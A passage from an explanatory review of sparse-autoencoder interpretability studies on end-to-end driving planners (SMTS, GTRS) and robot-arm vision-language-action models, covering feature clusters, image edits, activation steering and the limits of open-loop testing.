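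These scores partly predict closed-loop driving. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found that the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. But those planners ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to strong rule-based drivers, so the relationship is weak evidence about the effect of a small edit to one planner. Motzkus and Bernhard also don't say whether they ran both stages, and Cao and colleagues advise against reporting the EPDMS from the older test set without the second stage.

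The benchmark is especially lenient towards a planner that has become slower. If the car stops short of a junction, it loses some progress and the scene ends. On a real road, it would receive another image from the same place and might wait again, like the CARLA cars that never moved off. It might also brake for no reason and be hit from behind, which NAVSIM doesn't count as the car's fault. *NAVSIM* recommends also testing planners in a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA, but Motzkus and Bernhard report no such test of the edited planner.

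## Editing the road scene and steering the planner: the SMTS study

Gagvani and colleagues edited road scenes to study SMTS (Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer), a smaller planner than GTRS. They repainted traffic lights and added stop signs in real camera images, recorded which internal features changed, and then raised feature activations directly to see how the planned path changed. They believe they are the first to use SAEs on end-to-end driving, although *Driving the Wrong Way* appeared a few months earlier. Nobody made similar edits to check whether the "car ahead" features in GTRS respond to vehicles, traffic lights or both.

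All the study's tests are open loop and use recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. The planner produces one five-second path for each recorded moment.

### One query for the whole scene

SMTS receives the front camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds, and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). A linear layer turns the motion and the instruction into a vector of 384 numbers, called the query. A separate network turns the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, and four rounds of attention then bring information from these patches into the query.

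The planner generates 50 candidate paths from the final query. A scoring layer predicts how far each one will be from the path the human driver took, and the planner picks the one predicted to be closest. On the validation drives, the chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human one, compared with 1.48 metres for a version of GTRS trained on the same data.

The query is a convenient place to record activations because all the information the planner takes from the image passes through it. Each frame also has only one query, whereas GTRS has a separate vector for every candidate path. The SAE represents the final query using at most 24 of its 384 features, few enough to list beside the image.

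### Clusters that match the route instruction

Gagvani's team looked for groups of features that fire in the same scenes. They excluded features that fired in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of the 106,360 validation scenes, then linked any two of the remaining 258 whose firing correlated at 0.35 or above. This gave four clusters.

| Cluster | Features | Scenes that activate it most |
|---|---|---|
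| C0 | 64 | Straight on, slow or stopped |
| C1 | 36 | Left turn, slow or stopped |
| C2 | 34 | Straight on, fast |
| C3 | 27 | Right turn, slow or stopped |

They then assigned each scene to its most active cluster and labeled each cluster with the most common route instruction among its scenes. The labels matched the actual instruction for 98.3% of scenes.

That is weak evidence that the planner understands the road, because the instruction is one of its inputs. A network that ignored the camera could give the same result by passing the instruction through to the final query. Speed, which separates the two "straight on" clusters, is also an input. The clusters show that the SAE kept this information and put it in separate groups of features, but they don't show whether the planner uses the camera images.

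The overall accuracy of 98.3% should also be compared with a baseline. The method was right for 99.8% of "straight on" scenes, 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns. These figures can average 98.3% only if roughly 78% to 89% of the scenes are "straight on", so guessing "straight on" every time would be right for that share of scenes.

### How much comes from the camera

Gagvani and colleagues addressed this problem by recombining the inputs. They ran each of 9,000 validation images with every combination of the three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 m/s. This gave 54,000 sets of feature activations in which the instruction and the motion did not depend on the image.

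They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a quantity among its possible sources. Some of the variation comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a feature is 1 when the light is red and the car has been moving, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of red or green light and moving or stopped car are equally common, the image, the motion and the interaction between them each account for a third of the variation.

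| Source of variation in the SAE features | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Instruction and motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and instruction together | 7.2% |
| Image and motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image accounts for 14.3% directly and another 18.5% through interactions, or about a third in total. If the features only copied the other two inputs, every row involving the image would be zero, so these results are a good answer to the objection about the clusters.

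The exact shares depend on the combinations the researchers chose. More varied speeds would probably have increased the share for motion. Some combinations also make little sense, such as a picture of a fast road with a stopped car and an instruction to turn left. The image's share includes every difference among 9,000 pictures, from traffic lights to the weather.

The analysis covers the features but not the planned path. In the Alpamayo-1.5 tests described earlier, researchers removed one input at a time and measured how much the plan changed. Doing the same with SMTS would show how much of the camera's one-third share carries through to the planned path.

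### Repainting one traffic light

The next test changed only the image. For each of 1,000 scenes, an object detector listed what was in view, a vision-language model proposed at most one edit from a fixed list, and an image editor made the edit. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 95 in which a red light became green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

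The researchers ran SMTS on the original and the edited image with the same past motion and route instruction, so any difference in the features or the path must come from the image. In one pair, turning the green lights red strongly shifted a small set of features and changed the selected path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shifted a different set and shortened the path. These are selected examples, and the paper does not report how many of the 193 red lights made the planner stop.

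In the Breakout study, the game's own code drew the altered scenes, but a generative image editor can change much more than the researcher asked for. In one published failure, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. A feature whose activation falls after this edit may have responded to the missing cars rather than the sign. Smaller side effects, such as a slight texture change across the whole picture, would be harder to notice. A useful control would be to have the editor repaint something irrelevant, such as a shop sign, and measure how much the feature activations change.

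Adding objects seems to be harder than removing them. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside traffic scenes, reports that the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. An inserted vehicle can blend in well but have the wrong size, heading or lane. The stop-sign and pedestrian edits in the main SMTS analysis were all insertions.

Other driving studies check the edited images. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares six driving models on the same edits and uses a detector to verify every edit. *SparseWAM* (2026), whose initial edits included removing the vehicle ahead and adding a pedestrian, reports rejecting 1.82% of them. Gagvani and colleagues checked the proposed edits against their list but don't describe checking the edited images. Their later analysis uses only "successful" edits, a term they don't define.

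They also count as a failure a case in which the editor added a clear stop sign but the planned path became only slightly shorter. This could be evidence that SMTS sometimes responds too little to stop signs, rather than a fault in the edit. Leaving such cases out would make the connection between the image and the braking look stronger than it is.

### Raising one feature at a time

To steer the planner, the researchers raised one feature $i$ and left the others alone:

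$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation, $s_i$ is a step size that is usually the standard deviation of its activations when it is active, and $\alpha$ is 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. In an invented example, a feature with an activation of 0.6 and a step size of 0.2 rises to 1.0 when $\alpha$ is 2. The SAE's decoder turns the changed features back into a query, and the planner generates and scores new paths from it.

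They did this for the 340 features that fire in at least one validation scene, using the 64 scenes in which each feature was most active. The table shows the feature they ranked highest for each property of the plan. The changes listed are for $\alpha = 2$ and are measured in standard deviations of that property over the validation scenes.

| Property of the plan | Feature | Average change | Scenes with a consistent response |
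|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Sideways position at the end | 326 | +0.43 | 95% |
| Curvature | 118 | +0.47 | 64% |
| Spread of the 50 candidates | 250 | +0.65 | 100% |
| Gap between the two best scores | 228 | +3.03 | 83% |

Raising feature 137 increased the planned braking in all 64 scenes, and larger increases nearly always produced more braking. The paper doesn't convert the change into metres, so it is unclear how much sooner the car would stop.

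Feature 137 also shows how labels can mislead. It belongs to cluster C2, whose strongest scenes show fast driving straight ahead with slightly less braking than average, so someone watching it beside the video might well call it "open road". It may instead carry information about high speed, which could lead the planner to slow down, but the study doesn't test this.

The steering tests have other gaps. Each feature was already near its highest natural values in the 64 scenes, so raising it further may have produced queries that never occur in normal driving. The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same size, which mattered in the Sokoban study. It also doesn't report how well SMTS plans when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original query with no feature raised.

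### Responding to the light without controlling the brake

If a red light raises a feature's activation, and raising that activation makes the planner brake, the feature is a plausible link between the light and the braking. Gagvani and colleagues looked for such links among the features that responded most to each of three edits to the scene: turning a light red, adding a stop sign and adding a pedestrian. For each feature, they compared how much the edit changed its activation with how much steering the feature changed the planner's braking.

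The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172. This alignment seems weak, though the paper calls it consistent and moderate. A correlation that size accounts for about 3% of the variation and would need about 130 independent points to be significant at the 5% level. The paper doesn't give the number of points, and they may not be independent, because the same feature can appear under more than one edit.

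Even the 61% agreement may be partly due to chance. If three quarters of the features rose after the edits, and three quarters increased braking when steered, the signs would agree 62.5% of the time even if the two effects were unrelated.

A feature can respond strongly to a red light and still have little effect on braking. It may carry information that the later layers don't use for braking, or braking may require several features to change together, so that raising one alone would do little. The comparison also mixes different scenes, since the researchers measured the response to the light in the edited pictures and the effect on braking in the 64 scenes where the feature was naturally strongest.

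A more direct test would be to run SMTS on the red-light version of a single picture, with one feature set back to its value from the green-light version. If the path then changed from stopping to driving on, that feature would be part of the reason the planner stopped for this light. Resetting groups of features would show whether several of them jointly contribute to the stop.

A second comparison in the paper is closer to what an overlay shows. The researchers measured how the activation of each of 270 features correlated with the planner's output in unedited scenes, then checked whether that correlation predicted the effect of steering the feature.

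| Property of the plan | Same direction | Correlation across features |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 59.7% | 0.686 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 |

A feature's association with braking in recorded scenes correctly predicted whether raising the feature would increase or reduce braking for 56.7% of the features. The correlation of 0.434 suggests that strong associations are a better guide than weak ones. For curvature, the predictions were wrong more often than right. The researchers attribute this to the measure's sensitivity, which makes sense because curvature divides the change in heading by the distance travelled and becomes unstable when the car barely moves.

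### A small gain from rescoring the paths

The researchers also used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small network, called an adapter, to predict the scoring layer's error for each of the 50 candidate paths, and added that prediction to the original score. The rest of the planner stayed the same. The average error of the selected path fell by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres, and its average rank among the 50 candidates improved from 16.7 to 15.6.

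An adapter that received the original query instead of the SAE features reduced the error by 2.74%. Another, with an encoder of the same size as the SAE's but trained from scratch for this task, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding an adapter, and the SAE features reduced the error by roughly one more centimetre. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so random variation could explain part of that difference.

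The result shows that the original scoring layer doesn't fully use the query's information about which path is best. The SAE may also make this information slightly easier to use. But a feature can improve a score even if its label is wrong, so the gain isn't evidence that people have interpreted the features correctly. Being 5 centimetres closer to a recorded human path also doesn't mean that the car would drive more safely.

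### The same tests with feedback

A closed-loop version would need a simulator that draws a new camera image after each movement of the car. CARLA does this, but SMTS was trained on real photographs and would need retraining on CARLA's images. The alternative is a simulator built from recorded drives. *Beyond the Leaderboard* mentions several that can insert or redraw road users, and *TacitVLA* (2026) cites a closed-loop driving challenge that NVIDIA set up this year using its AlpaSim simulator.

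The researcher would turn the traffic light red in the simulated world, so that it stayed red in every image as the car approached. For steering, they would start four runs from the same saved state: one with the normal planner, one with the SAE's reconstruction alone, one with the chosen feature raised at every step, and one with a random feature raised by the same amount. They could compare where the car stopped, whether it hit anything, and whether it moved off when the light turned green.

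That last measurement matters because past motion strongly influences the SMTS features. Once steering the planner slows the car, the motion history includes the lower speed, which changes the features again. The car could stay stopped long after the reason for braking had gone, like the CARLA cars with the inertia problem.

*Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) describes turning edited traffic scenes into continuous video and counting collisions as planners drive through them. It edits the scenes but not the planners' activations. So far, closed-loop tests of SAE features have mainly used robot arms.

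### Robot arms that hover over the soup

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Their viewer shows a heat map of feature activations lined up with the camera frames. In the model $\pi_{0.5}$, one feature was active whenever the gripper was above an object it was about to pick up.

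They then raised this feature from the tenth step of an episode onwards, in three simulated tasks that included putting a can of soup in a basket. The arm moved to the object and hovered without picking it up. When they raised another feature, which was normally active while the arm carried something, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In both cases the effect matched the label and persisted while the model received new images, which the SMTS tests couldn't show. However, the sample was small, with only three tasks per feature.

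These two features were also unusual, because an automatic classifier labelled 98.4% of the features in their layer as memorised, meaning tied to a particular episode or scene. A memorised feature can look meaningful in one video but never fire in another.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran a check that the SMTS steering tests lack. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, changed nothing else, and let the robot act. In OpenVLA, using an SAE that reproduced 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer cut the success rate from 68% to zero. The arm typically stopped moving, so the next image was the same and the arm stayed stuck. $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded at least 95% of the time. For their steering tests, the team therefore added only the change that steering made in the reconstruction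 to the original activations, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture.

The SMTS study also compared ways of choosing which features to test, by setting features in OpenVLA to zero one at a time. Zeroing features whose activation changed sharply at key moments of the movement lowered success to 48.8% on average, while zeroing those that were most active around the same moments lowered it only to 63.8%. Zeroing randomly chosen features had no clear effect (68.7%). For someone reading an overlay, this suggests paying more attention to when a trace changes than to how high it is.

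The pattern did not hold in two parts of $\pi_{0.5}$. In one, removing any single feature had little effect, while in the other, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail. Smaller changes there were more informative. Amplifying one feature by half made the arm lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and the task still succeeded in all 20 trials. A second feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres, though that feature came from the random sample. On a real arm, suppressing selected features moved the gripper away from the coloured chips it was meant to approach, but the researchers could not reliably choose which colour it went to.

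A fixed steering strength may also be too crude when the situation keeps changing. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes using a feedback controller to adjust the strength at each step, and reports that this preserves task success better than fixed steering.

Successful steering can still leave a feature's meaning uncertain. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out that an object and its usual position go together in training, so steering one feature can't show whether it represents the object or the position. They copied activations from one task into $\pi_{0.5}$ while its input showed another, and the arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during recording. In all 50 trials the gripper went to the block's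 original position, where it closed on nothing or picked up whatever block was there.

A traffic-light feature could have the same problem, because lamps usually appear in the same part of the picture. Before calling it a red-light feature, a researcher could move the lamp to the other side of the junction, and then put a red lamp over a lane the car isn't using.
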